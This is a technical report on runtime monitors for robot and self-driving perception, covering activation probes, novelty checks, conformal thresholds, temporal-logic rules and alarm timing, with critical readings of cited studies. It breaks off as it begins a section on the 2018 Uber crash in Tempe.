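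An empty view should shift belief from "not yet seen" to "absent", as in the example of the cereal box and the drawer. Koh and colleagues' update treats both possibilities alike, so the robot can look everywhere, find nothing and be no surer that the object is missing. Monitor builders should avoid this gap. Koh and colleagues define deferring as a refusal to grasp, not as a finding that the object is absent. On the real robot, they falsely reported five grasps to the system as failures, and it recovered from all five. When they reported that the camera could not reach a new viewpoint, the system deferred in all five trials, although the target was there each time.

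## Unfamiliar objects and changed conditions

A probe that tells bowls from plates has no output for a glove left on the table. Whatever the activations are, it can only compute one number for "bowl" and one for "plate".

How misleading those numbers are depends partly on the probe's design. Many classifiers use a softmax, which turns the scores s into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(bowl) = e^s(bowl) / (e^s(bowl) + e^s(plate))

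If the glove gets scores of −2.0 for "bowl" and −3.5 for "plate", p(bowl) is 0.82. A real bowl with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 also gets 0.82, because p(bowl) depends only on the difference between the two scores. With a separate sigmoid for each label, the real bowl would get 0.88 for "bowl" and the glove only 0.12.

Separate sigmoids are therefore safer, but they don't solve the problem. Training never constrained the scores for gloves, so a glove with a rounded edge might well score 2.0 for "bowl". If both outputs are low, the probe can't distinguish a glove from an empty table. The builder needs a second check that tests whether the activations resemble those used to build the probe.

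Such a check always measures familiarity against a particular set of recordings. The robot's image encoder may have been trained on thousands of web photographs of gloves, but a glove would still count as unfamiliar if the builder's recordings contain none.

### Comparing activations with stored ones

The most direct check measures how far the current activations h are from the nearest stored ones:

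d(h) = min over i of |h − hᵢ|

where each hᵢ comes from a stored frame and |h − hᵢ| is the straight-line distance. With stored activations of (1.0, 2.0) and (1.2, 1.8), a new frame at (3.0, 0.5) is 2.5 from the first and 2.2 from the second, so d = 2.2. The two stored frames are only 0.28 apart, so the new one is clearly unusual.

Some monitors compare directions instead of distances. Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025), in *Adapting by Analogy*, use the cosine similarity,

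similarity = h·hᵢ / (|h| |hᵢ|)

and ask a person for help when it is too low. Their printed formula takes the smallest similarity over all the training frames, which is the worst match. A builder who wants the nearest match should take the largest.

Both checks get slower as the set of recordings grows. One way to avoid this is to group the stored activations into clusters and measure the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Another is random network distillation, which *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies to a robot policy's activations. This method uses a network g with fixed random weights and trains a second network f to reproduce g's outputs on activations from successful runs. The novelty score for an activation h is |f(h) − g(h)|. It is small for activations like those in the training runs and tends to be larger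 for others, because f was not trained on them. Römer and colleagues trained f on 50 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 per task on real robots.

Other monitors record the normal range of each neuron's activation. *Outside the Box* (2019) puts a box around the normal activations of a layer and treats an input as novel if its activations fall outside the box. A Gaussian monitor instead stores the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation and checks how many standard deviations the current value is from the mean.

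Checking each neuron separately can miss unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons both have values near 1 for bowls and near 5 for plates, and the glove produces 1 and 5. Each value is normal by itself, and a single box around all the training data contains the point (1, 5). Separate boxes around the bowls and the plates would exclude it. For this reason, *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines a Gaussian for each neuron with boxes around clusters.

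Large layers cause the opposite problem, false alarms. A normally distributed value lies more than three standard deviations from its mean only 0.27 percent of the time. But with 100 independent neurons, at least one is that far out in 24 percent of normal frames, and with 4,096 neurons this happens in practically every frame. The monitor therefore has to count the out-of-range neurons and raise an alarm only when the count exceeds a threshold. *Into the Unknown* (2020) also criticizes box monitors for giving only a yes or a no, which leaves nothing to adjust as new kinds of object appear. It proposes a distance-based monitor instead.

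*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues) extended activation monitoring from classifiers to object detectors. *BAM* (2024) does the same with box abstractions, without retraining or altering the detector. A monitor that examines each reported object can catch a glove that the detector has labelled "bowl", but not a glove for which the detector proposes no bounding box.

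Matching images to text can name something unusual that the checks above can only flag. Some image networks are trained together with a text network, so that a picture of a glove and the word "glove" produce similar vectors. A program can then compare part of an image with a list of words and pick the closest, and including a new object only requires adding a word to the list. Gupta and colleagues use one such tool, Grounded Segment Anything, to find the image regions that fit a word. When their robot meets its first pencil, a person tells it to match pencils with pens, the tool marks both, and the robot reuses what it learned about pens.

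But someone has to supply the words to match against. If the list contains only "bowl" and "plate", the glove is labeled as whichever is closer, as with the softmax. Monitoring a VLA this way has another limit. One of OpenVLA's two image encoders, SigLIP, was trained on pictures paired with text, but the activations of the later layers can't be compared directly with a word's vector. In practice, a separate network matches words to the picture, and its answer may differ from what the robot's network represents.

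### Comparing observations with a prediction

A robot with a world model can also check whether the scene develops as predicted. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, compute

D = |observed state − predicted state|²

where each state is a list of 128 numbers, half from the shape of the scene and half from the robot's own position. If D passes a threshold, a separate program finds which object has moved, and the robot continues on predicted states until it has realigned itself with the object. On a real arm with displaced objects, this succeeded in 83.3 percent of runs, compared with 3.3 percent without the predictions. These figures measure the whole system, including the program that locates the object, so they reveal little about how accurate the mismatch detector is.

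A mismatch indicates unexpected change rather than unfamiliarity. D should jump if someone drops the glove on the table halfway through a task, but it may stay low throughout if the glove was there from the start, because the prediction then begins from a state that already includes it.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, compute the mismatch separately for each patch of the image. Their network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number z that describes a patch. Leaving out a constant, the patch's score is the average of

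(z − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ

If the network predicted 0.4 and observes 0.7, the first term is 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and only 0.5 when σ is 0.3, so the same difference counts for more where the network was confident. *PATCH* then discards changes caused by the robot's own motion, keeps only patches along the path the arm is about to take, and raises an alarm only if the mismatch lasts.

The monitor also avoids learning a new object as part of the normal scene. Where observed values differ greatly from predicted ones, it stores the predicted values, so an obstacle that stays put continues to produce a mismatch.

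### Harmless novelty and familiar failures

*PATCH* was built to ignore harmless changes, and Zhou and colleagues tested this on 400 short recordings of two tasks, folding a towel and putting a cup in a rack. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm, which is the correct response only in the last column.

| Monitor | Normal run | Clutter away from the arm's path | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
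|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| Novelty and action uncertainty | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% |
| Change in image patches | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

Static clutter away from the arm's path is novel but harmless, and the distance monitor raised an alarm on it 78 percent of the time. The monitor worked as designed, since the scene had changed, but the robot didn't need an alarm for that change.

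Zhou and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it responds to a lasting change in the arm's path. *PATCH* detects the same kind of change, which gave it an advantage over monitors built for other purposes. The test also leaves out unfamiliar objects that the robot has to handle. *PATCH* needs a fixed, calibrated camera because it projects the arm's path into the image, which rules out most mobile robots for now.

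Failures on familiar inputs are just as easy to find. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran a version of OpenVLA on unaltered scenes from LIBERO-10, the task set it had been trained on. It failed in 43 of 100 episodes, and a perfect novelty detector would not have raised an alarm in any of them. *Outside the Box* treats such errors as a separate problem that needs its own method.

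Römer and colleagues try to cover both cases by combining the novelty score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Their system, FIPER, has the policy generate many plans for the same frame. The plans' entropy is low when they fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high when they scatter. FIPER raises an alarm only when novelty and entropy have both been high over a short time window.

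FIPER's evaluation covered five tasks with a mix of familiar and altered conditions. FIPER caught 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 35 percent of successful runs. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, with the thresholds unchanged, it caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95 percent of successful runs. The nearest-cluster monitor raised false alarms on 76 percent of successful runs.

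FIPER flags a failure only when it detects both novelty and indecision, so it would probably miss the error when a robot confidently fetches the wrong fruit in a familiar kitchen.

### A black rectangle in OpenVLA's camera image

Mahato and Ren's main question was whether OpenVLA's activations give warning when a changed image is about to make the robot fail. They used five LIBERO-10 tasks with 20 episodes each and altered only the picture that the model received:

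- A black rectangle covering part of the image cut success from 57 to 17 percent.
- Camera jitter, which shifts the picture and fills the exposed edge with black, was the first test of whether a probe trained on the rectangle would still work.
- A colour shift was meant as another, but OpenVLA succeeded in all 100 episodes, so there were no failures to predict.

The colour result is strange because the same model failed 43 times with the right colours and the same starting states. There is no obvious reason why wrong colours would help, and the result may be a recording error. It is not good evidence that colour changes are harmless.

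At each step, the researchers recorded one activation vector, from the last action token the model generated. They trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. A program set the moment of failure at the first wrong grasp, dropped object or stretch without progress or, if none of these occurred, at the end of the episode. Nobody checked these times by hand. The table shows results for the probe on layer 16, the best of the three layers they tried, using only steps from failed episodes.

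| Condition | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle (used for training) | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Camera jitter | 0.689 | 0.062 |

The AUROC of 0.972 may overstate how well the probe generalizes, because the training and test episodes shared their tasks, starting states and random seed. They also shared the rectangle's position, which depended only on the seed, task, episode number and timestep. Running the simulator again under these conditions can produce a near replay. If the robot drops a mug at step 210 of an episode, the probe can do well on the replay by learning what the activations look like around step 200 of that episode, without learning anything general about failure.

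Splitting the data by episode, the usual protection against near-copies, doesn't help here because the copy has its own episode number. The test needs starting states or seeds that were absent from the probe's training data. Until someone runs that test, 0.972 shows only that a weighted sum can separate these particular steps, and the probe may do far worse on new episodes.

The drop to 0.689 is also hard to interpret. Jitter changes the robot's movements, so the episodes are no longer replays, and the disturbance is also unfamiliar. Either change could have lowered the score. The tasks and starting states were unchanged, so the score could be lower still in a new kitchen. Mahato and Ren also point out that the probe may be detecting general image quality or progress through the task. Elapsed time alone might score fairly well, since the steps before a failure come late in an episode and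 the comparison steps come early.

Mahato and Ren then turned the scores into warnings. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of steps in unaltered episodes would exceed it, and started a warning after two such steps in a row. The probe gave 3.32 warnings per unaltered episode. OpenVLA fails in many of these episodes, so some of the warnings may have been justified. But a robot that stopped at every warning would stop about three times per episode under the conditions it was trained for. The rate could be higher in new episodes, because they chose the threshold using these same ones.

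### Why a conformal threshold loses its guarantee

The guarantee behind a conformal threshold assumes that new successful runs are comparable with the calibration runs, and changed conditions break that assumption. In the earlier example, with 19 calibration runs and a 10 percent false-alarm target, the threshold is the 18th smallest excess over the mean score curve.

Suppose the 19 excesses are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.8, so the threshold, the 18th value, is 2.7. A new lamp then adds 0.5 to the excess of every successful run without making the task harder. Runs that would have had an excess of 2.3 or more now exceed the threshold. These are 6 of the 19, so about 32 percent of successful runs set off a false alarm instead of 10 percent.

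A shift can also lower the scores. Failing runs may then stay below the threshold, and the robot gets no signal that this has happened. False alarms also become rarer, which can make the monitor appear to have improved.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER with a threshold that carries the formal guarantee. They set false-alarm targets of 1 to 10 percent, but FIPER raised false alarms on 16 percent of successful runs. The test included altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same runs to train the novelty detector and set the threshold, which the proof doesn't allow, so the altered conditions may not explain the whole gap.

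### SAFECAST: training and calibrating on disturbed runs

If calibration fails because the new conditions are missing from the calibration set, an obvious remedy is to put some of them in. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, published in August, did this for SAFE, the monitor that turns a VLA's last-layer activations into a risk score. It works like this:

1. Take a task the robot already does, and change something that shouldn't affect the right movement. They added objects that have nothing to do with the task, or reworded the instruction.
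2. Run the robot again under the changed conditions and record whether it succeeds. The old label can't be reused, because the robot may now behave differently.
3. In simulation, reject runs whose hand movements are too similar to those of a run already in the training set.
4. Add some of the new runs to the monitor's training data and others to its calibration set.

The next tests introduced stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and the table shows its average over false-alarm targets from 10 to 90 percent. The last two columns show what Rajaprakash and colleagues call ROC-AUC.

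| Test | F1, always predicting failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | ROC-AUC, SAFE | ROC-AUC, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row. The gains in ROC-AUC are statistically significant except for OpenVLA, whose gain was the largest but also varied the most.

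On the real robot with π0, however, SAFECAST's F1 of 0.54 is well below the 0.73 of a rule that always predicts failure. That rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of runs that fail, so its F1 implies that about 58 percent of the runs failed. The rule is useless in practice because it would never let the robot finish, so its higher score partly shows that F1 is a poor measure when failures are this common. But SAFECAST's own score is also low. At the 10 percent false-alarm target, its F1 is 0.30, which means it catches only about a fifth of the failures unless its alarms are less accurate than random ones.

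The ROC-AUC figures from Rajaprakash and colleagues can't be compared with the AUROCs elsewhere in this report. An ordinary AUROC covers every possible threshold, but theirs is the area under only the points they get by varying the false-alarm target. If false alarms reach only 40 percent at the loosest setting, the area can't exceed 0.4 even for a perfect monitor. A score of 0.38 is therefore not worse than guessing, as it would be for an ordinary AUROC. The score can also rise just because the thresholds cover a wider range. For π0 on the real robot, changing the calibration set but not the probe's training data raised it from 0.26 to 0.34.

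One half of the method is more useful than the other to a builder who wants few false alarms. The table shows F1 on the real robot at the 10 percent target.

| Disturbed runs added to | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (SAFE) | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Calibration only | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Training only | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Adding the runs only to the training set worked best for both models. Successful runs with disturbances probably have higher risk scores than ordinary ones, so including them in the calibration set raises the threshold, and the monitor misses more failures. That may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms under changed conditions.

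More variety didn't reliably help either. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried coloured lighting, new table surfaces, passive sentences and instructions such as not to put the bowl anywhere except on the plate. Pooling these variations mostly gave worse results than the original combination of extra objects and reworded instructions. Simulated data was more useful. A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on real disturbed runs reached an average F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real data.

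SAFECAST doesn't restore the formal guarantee, as its developers acknowledge. The guarantee would require the calibration set to have the same mixture of ordinary and disturbed runs as the robot meets in use, and nobody knows that mixture in advance.

### A test plan for unfamiliar conditions

Testing a probe on new frames of the same objects shows little about how it will handle an unfamiliar object, such as a glove. The test has to withhold entire categories of objects from the probe's training, from the stored activations, and from the choice of layer and threshold.

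1. **Withhold object classes.** Leave out all gloves, and anything a person might confuse with one, such as oven mitts. Record how often the probe assigns the withheld objects to a known class, and how often the novelty check flags them. The number of classes matters more than the number of frames. If the check flags all of 10 withheld classes, the true share could still be as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, and 500 frames of a single glove count as one class.
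2. **Withhold scenes.** Use tables, rooms and starting states that appear nowhere in the training data. In simulation, change the random seed as well, so that no test episode replays a training episode.
3. **Withhold types of disturbance.** If the training data includes black rectangles and extra objects, test on jitter and lighting. Choose the strength on separate data so that the robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Otherwise, as with the colour shift, there is nothing to predict.
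4. **Change one thing at a time, then everything together.** A drop in the score is much easier to explain when only the objects are new. The combined test is closer to a first day in someone else's kitchen.
5. **Report four groups separately:** familiar successes, unfamiliar successes, familiar failures and unfamiliar failures. A monitor that raises alarms on both unfamiliar groups and neither familiar one is a novelty detector, whatever its AUROC for failure.
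6. **Include a monitor that sees only the camera images.** Mahato and Ren note that without one, their results can't show whether the activations add anything to what the pixels already reveal.

For uncertainty ranges, resample whole episodes instead of single steps.

### When someone retrains the robot's model

A probe is fitted to one set of weights and can fail when the network is retrained. Suppose a layer has two activations, (2, 0) when there is a cup and (0, 0) when there isn't. The probe computes h₁ − 1, where h₁ is the first activation, so its score is +1 with a cup and −1 without. After retraining, the layer might produce (0, 2) for a cup, and the next layer might use the second activation instead of the first. The robot behaves as before, but the probe's score is now −1 in every frame, so the monitor reports that the cup is missing even when it is there.

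Novelty checks also depend on the weights they were built with. Retraining can move the activations so that ordinary frames fall outside every box, or shrink them so that an unfamiliar object, such as a glove, falls inside one.

Even small updates count. Rajaprakash and colleagues had to fine-tune π0 on 20 demonstrations before it succeeded at all on their robot, and a probe built for the original version would have needed testing again. They then kept the model frozen, as Mahato and Ren did, so neither study shows how large an update an old probe can survive. After each update, the builder should:

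1. Run the stored, labelled images through the new model and score the old probe on the new activations. If it does as well as before on every object, it may still be usable. An average over all objects could hide the loss of one.
2. Otherwise, train a new probe on the new activations. The labels for "cup" or "bowl" remain valid, because the images haven't changed.
3. Rebuild the stored activations, boxes or Gaussians from the new model, and choose new thresholds.
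4. Record new runs for any monitor that predicts failure. The old success and failure labels describe how the previous model behaved, and the new one may succeed where the old one failed.
5. Repeat the tests with withheld objects, scenes and disturbances, along with any test of whether the readout affects the robot's movements. The best layer may have changed as well.

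## Running a monitor on a deployed robot

Some perception errors show up only across several frames. A detector that reports no cup may be right, but if it reported a cup half a second ago and nobody has moved the cup, it is wrong. A deployed monitor therefore needs rules that compare frames. It also has to raise alarms early enough for the robot to respond.

### One rule over six frames

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Take the rule "an object seen in the path stays on record until its place is seen empty". In temporal logic it becomes

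G (seen → (record W empty))

G means "at every frame", the arrow means "if … then", and W means "until, or forever if that moment never comes".

A monitor can't wait to see what happens later, so it uses an equivalent rule that looks back. For each object it stores one yes-or-no value:

must remember = seen now, or (had to remember in the last frame, and place not seen empty now)

It raises an alarm whenever this value is "yes" and the robot's record lacks the object. Suppose someone slides a cereal box in front of the cup and later takes both away:

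| Frame | Scene | Cup seen | Place seen empty | Must remember | On the robot's record | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup in the path | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | Box hides the cup | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | Still hidden | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | Still hidden | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | Box and cup gone | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | Bare table | no | yes | no | no | no |

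The "place seen empty" column needs a source separate from the detector, such as a depth camera with a clear view of the spot. If the builder used "the detector reports no cup", the monitor would cancel the obligation at frame 2 and never raise an alarm. The "record" column can come from the planner's object list or, for a network without one, from a probe on the activations that the robot's movements depend on.

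A rule like this can turn an error in one frame into a lasting one. After a single false "seen", the monitor records a cup that never existed, and the alarm continues for as long as the place stays hidden. At 10 frames per second, one false sighting in 1,000 frames adds up to 36 per hour. A single false "empty" removes a real cup from the record. Requiring two or three frames to agree reduces both errors but delays the alarm, and an expiry time limits how long a nonexistent object can stay in the record.

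DIARC's contradiction check compares facts within a frame, so it would flag nothing in frames 3 and 4, where the cup no longer appears.

### PerceMon: rules for a detector's output

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks such rules on the output of an object detector and a tracker, which gives each object an ID that it should keep from frame to frame. Their logic can refer to "every object in the frame", however many there are. They give two example rules:

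- **Consistent detection.** If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is well inside the image, the same ID must have appeared in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
- **Smooth movement.** An object's box must overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent.

The consistency rule starts from the objects in the current frame and checks them against earlier frames. When a cyclist vanishes from the detector's output, no current object breaks the rule, so the monitor raises an alarm only when the cyclist reappears. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also triggers an alarm, although the detector has made no error. To catch a disappearance as it happens, a builder needs a rule that starts from the objects in the previous frame, as the cup rule does.

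Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in a driving simulator, with a cyclist in poor light and a partly hidden pedestrian. With ten objects in view, checking each rule took about 0.6 milliseconds per frame. This time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule refers to at once. The team did not measure how many detector errors the rules catch. Neither rule can catch an object that the detector has never reported.

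### Rules over learned embeddings

Two methods from May 2026 apply temporal rules to embeddings, the lists of numbers that an image encoder computes for each picture. Kapoor and colleagues define a concept by its distance from reference images, as in the example of the gripper and the ungrasped object. Each frame's margin is the threshold minus the distance, which gave 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019 in that example. The score of an "always" rule is the smallest margin, and that of an "eventually" rule is the largest. The rule "the object is always ungrasped" therefore scores −0.019, which means that the robot narrowly broke it.

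They can set the threshold to guarantee that, in at least 90 percent of comparable new runs, the monitor will recognise the concept in every frame where it holds. For each calibration run, they take the largest distance among the frames where the concept holds. They then rank these distances and choose the threshold by rank, as in the earlier example with 19 calibration runs.

The guarantee limits missed detections of a concept but not false ones. This suits "the gripper is near a person", but not "the place is empty", because a loose threshold would cause the monitor to classify occupied places as empty and cancel real objects. For the cup rule, a builder should calibrate "the place is occupied" instead. The guarantee also weakens when a rule combines concepts. If two concepts are calibrated separately at 90 percent, the guarantee for both together is only 80 percent.

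In a simulated driving task, the guaranteed threshold raised recall for "the car has reached its goal" from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the method reached an average F1 of 0.817 with its best threshold and 0.789 with the guaranteed one. Of two monitors that measure how unusual the embeddings are, the better one reached 0.790.

Kapoor and colleagues also used five real recordings from DROID. Their monitor got the order of the task phases right in four of the five, and its mean F1 for the phases of each task was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model. But they took the correct answers from how far the gripper was open, which a robot can read from its own sensor, so the test provides little evidence about objects that the robot might have missed.

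In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) wanted to let operators change the rule without retraining the monitor. Their network estimates safety margins from images, such as how far the nearest pedestrian is beyond the required distance. The monitor then subtracts an error allowance derived from calibration runs. If the smallest estimated margin over the last five frames is 1.5 metres and the allowance is 0.9, the monitor certifies a margin of at least 0.6 metres. If the estimate is 0.5 metres, the result is negative and the monitor outputs "uncertain".

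The rolling monitor estimates the current margins and stores them, so its error allowance has to cover the worst error in the whole time window. The semantic-basis monitor directly predicts the smallest and largest values of seven margins over five window lengths, for a total of 70 numbers. The table compares the two designs on the rule "the space in front has stayed clear", which held almost all the time. Each cell gives the error allowance, then the share of moments the monitor certified as safe.

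| Data and length of window | Rolling | Semantic-basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossroad, 1 step back | 0.21 / 98.6% | 0.33 / 98.9% |
| Simulated crossroad, 16 steps back | 2.25 / 60.0% | 0.56 / 87.4% |
| Waymo recordings, 1 step back | 0.91 / 98.1% | 0.81 / 98.1% |
| Waymo recordings, 16 steps back | 2.94 / 74.4% | 1.91 / 85.5% |

The certified margin is guaranteed to be correct with at least 90 percent probability at a random moment of a new run. A single calibration can cover every rule built from the same parts, but each allowance in the table covers only one rule, which makes it smaller.

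A monitor can meet a 90 percent guarantee and still certify a large share of unsafe moments as safe. One safety-critical rule held in 96 percent of the Waymo timesteps. Of the other 4 percent, the semantic-basis monitor certified 31.9 percent as safe, and the rolling monitor 10.4 percent. These errors barely affect the average because unsafe moments are so rare. Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee that covers whole runs, and it produced no false certificates. But under this guarantee, for a rule that held in 62 percent of timesteps, the semantic-basis monitor certified only 4.3 percent and the rolling monitor 3.0 percent.

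The Waymo test used small bird's-eye drawings of recorded traffic as input, so it doesn't show what happens when a real camera or detector misses a car. Hoxha and colleagues also trained an encoder specifically for the monitor. To check what a robot's own network represents, a builder would have to apply the same kind of rule to a readout from that network.

### An alarm budget for a stopped car

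In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly an alarm has to come when a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The calculation was part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Their lidar detector runs at 10 frames per second. If the detector misses the stopped vehicle in nine consecutive frames, the tracker drops it, and the car then stops braking and may speed up.

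In the worst case, the car has been braking gently from 40 km/h and has slowed to about 29 km/h when the tracker drops the vehicle 19.65 metres ahead. If the car accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 34 km/h with 15.5 metres left. Its hardest braking, 2.86 m/s², needs

v² / 2a = 9.38² / (2 × 2.86) = 15.4 metres

so any further delay means a crash. At 10 frames per second, 0.48 seconds is about five more misses. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the nine and the five in a safety case for a camera detector.

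The brakes must be fully on within 1.4 seconds of the first miss, which is the time taken by nine misses and five more. If the monitor waits for three suspicious frames (0.3 seconds) and needs 0.05 seconds to compute, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, 0.75 seconds are left. These three delays are only examples, and a builder should measure them on the actual vehicle.

An alarm in the first 0.9 seconds also allows a milder response, because the tracker still has the stopped vehicle on record. The system only has to keep that record and continue braking gently, so an unnecessary alarm would do little harm. After 0.9 seconds, the car needs to brake harder. The milder response is possible only if the detector had already found the vehicle.

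The limit on false alarms is just as strict. At ten frames per second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so one that brakes on 0.1 percent of good frames would brake needlessly 36 times an hour. Limiting false stops to one every ten hours would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 360,000. TRIM is far above that, with false alarms on 24 percent of good frames even at its 50 percent recall setting. Requiring several alarms in a row before braking helps less than one might expect, because the cause of a false alarm usually persists into the next frame.

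Misses persist for the same reason, which weakens the safety case. Salay and colleagues assumed that misses are independent and estimated that at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches would contain 14 misses. They acknowledge that a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If even one stopped car in 1,000 were like that, the rate would be ten times their estimate. Nearly 90 percent of the estimated risk comes from crowded scenes, for which they had only 67 frames with three misses.

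Salvi and colleagues tested five monitors that use the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to predict when the detector will miss a car ahead. A monitor that raised alarms at random caught about 40 percent of the dangerous misses and interrupted the system needlessly on 43 percent of frames. A neural network caught about 85 percent, with needless interruptions on 77 percent of frames. Their own monitor, based on readable rules, interrupted only 3 percent of frames but caught none of the dangerous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have done as well on safety without interrupting any frames, though they count the low interruption rate in their monitor's favour. The test contained only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the percentages caught could easily change.

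### Internal readouts and independent checks

A readout from the robot's own network is fast and needs no extra sensor, but it can't recover information that the network's sensor didn't capture. Adding a second sensor can help, but how much depends on how often the two sensors fail at the same time.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5 percent of stopped cars. If their misses are independent, both miss the same car in 0.25 percent of cases. If half of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause such as heavy spray, both miss it in about 2.6 percent of cases, about ten times as often. A builder should therefore measure how often both sensors miss the same car instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

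A vision-language model can serve as an outside judge that watches the robot's camera video. Agia combined GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a check on whether a policy's successive plans agree. They tested the combination on a real robot that pushes a chair, with ten failed and ten successful runs:

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
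| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Either one | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Each monitor caught failures that the other missed, although 20 runs are too few for exact rates. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to reply, ten times the total time available for the stopped car. Agia therefore uses it only for failures that develop slowly, such as a robot that stalls. A smaller model on the robot can be much faster; RoboMonitor takes 0.2 seconds per prediction. The model that judges the run also needs input that shows how the scene changes. In a simulated box-closing task where GPT-4o received a single image instead of a video, it raised an alarm on every run, including the successful ones.

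A robot with several perception modules can also compare their outputs. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes PerSyS, a system by Antonante and colleagues that adapts a method for finding faulty processors in a multiprocessor computer. Suppose the lidar and the radar both report a car and the camera doesn't. If at most one of the three can be wrong, the camera is at fault. With only two modules, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which module is at fault. If the camera and the lidar both miss a car that the radar detects, the same reasoning would wrongly identify the radar as faulty. The method also depends on a correct model of how the modules' outputs should relate.

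| Check | Errors it can share with the robot's perception | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | Anything the sensor or earlier layers lost | Often under 1 ms | Labels, and new tests after retraining |
| Second sensor | Causes that affect both, such as spray | At least one frame of that sensor | Hardware and alignment |
| Vision-language judge | Objects hidden from the shared camera | 0.2 to 14 s in the examples above | Computing power or a network connection |
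| Comparison of modules | Errors that most modules make together | Until the slowest module reports | Several modules for the same fact |

Internal readouts are most useful for finding where information was lost. If a second sensor detects a cup and the probe's score for a cup is also high, the fault probably occurred after perception. An independent sensor is a safer basis for deciding whether to brake, because it can detect an object even when no information about it reached the network.

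### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm justifies a response if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the harm it is likely to cause. If p is the chance of harm without the response, M the size of that harm and F the cost of responding needlessly, the robot should respond when

p > F / (F + M)

If a collision is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop when p, the probability of a collision if it continues, exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. Most missed objects would not lead to a collision, so p should be lower than the chance that a frame contains a miss. At TRIM's 95 percent setting, even an unflagged frame has a 4 percent chance of containing a miss, so a car that used this figure for p would never drive.

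Slowing down is usually the mildest response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. With gentle braking, a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 8 metres from 20 km/h. But slowing down may not be enough. In May 2026, Waymo recalled driverless cars because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

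Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops can be hit from behind, and the robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate had to lift the pan because stopping would have let the wax overheat. A builder has to decide what "safe" means for each task, and sometimes for each phase of a task.

A slow robot arm that loses track of an object behind a bowl has time to look again, and it can often move its camera to see behind the bowl. Moving can knock the object over, so the arm should first back away along a path it has already travelled. A car with half a second left to react doesn't have time to look again.

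Asking a person for help works only if someone is paying attention and has enough time to respond. Salvi and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms would mean frequent requests for the driver to take over. People who get many needless requests may stop taking them seriously.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

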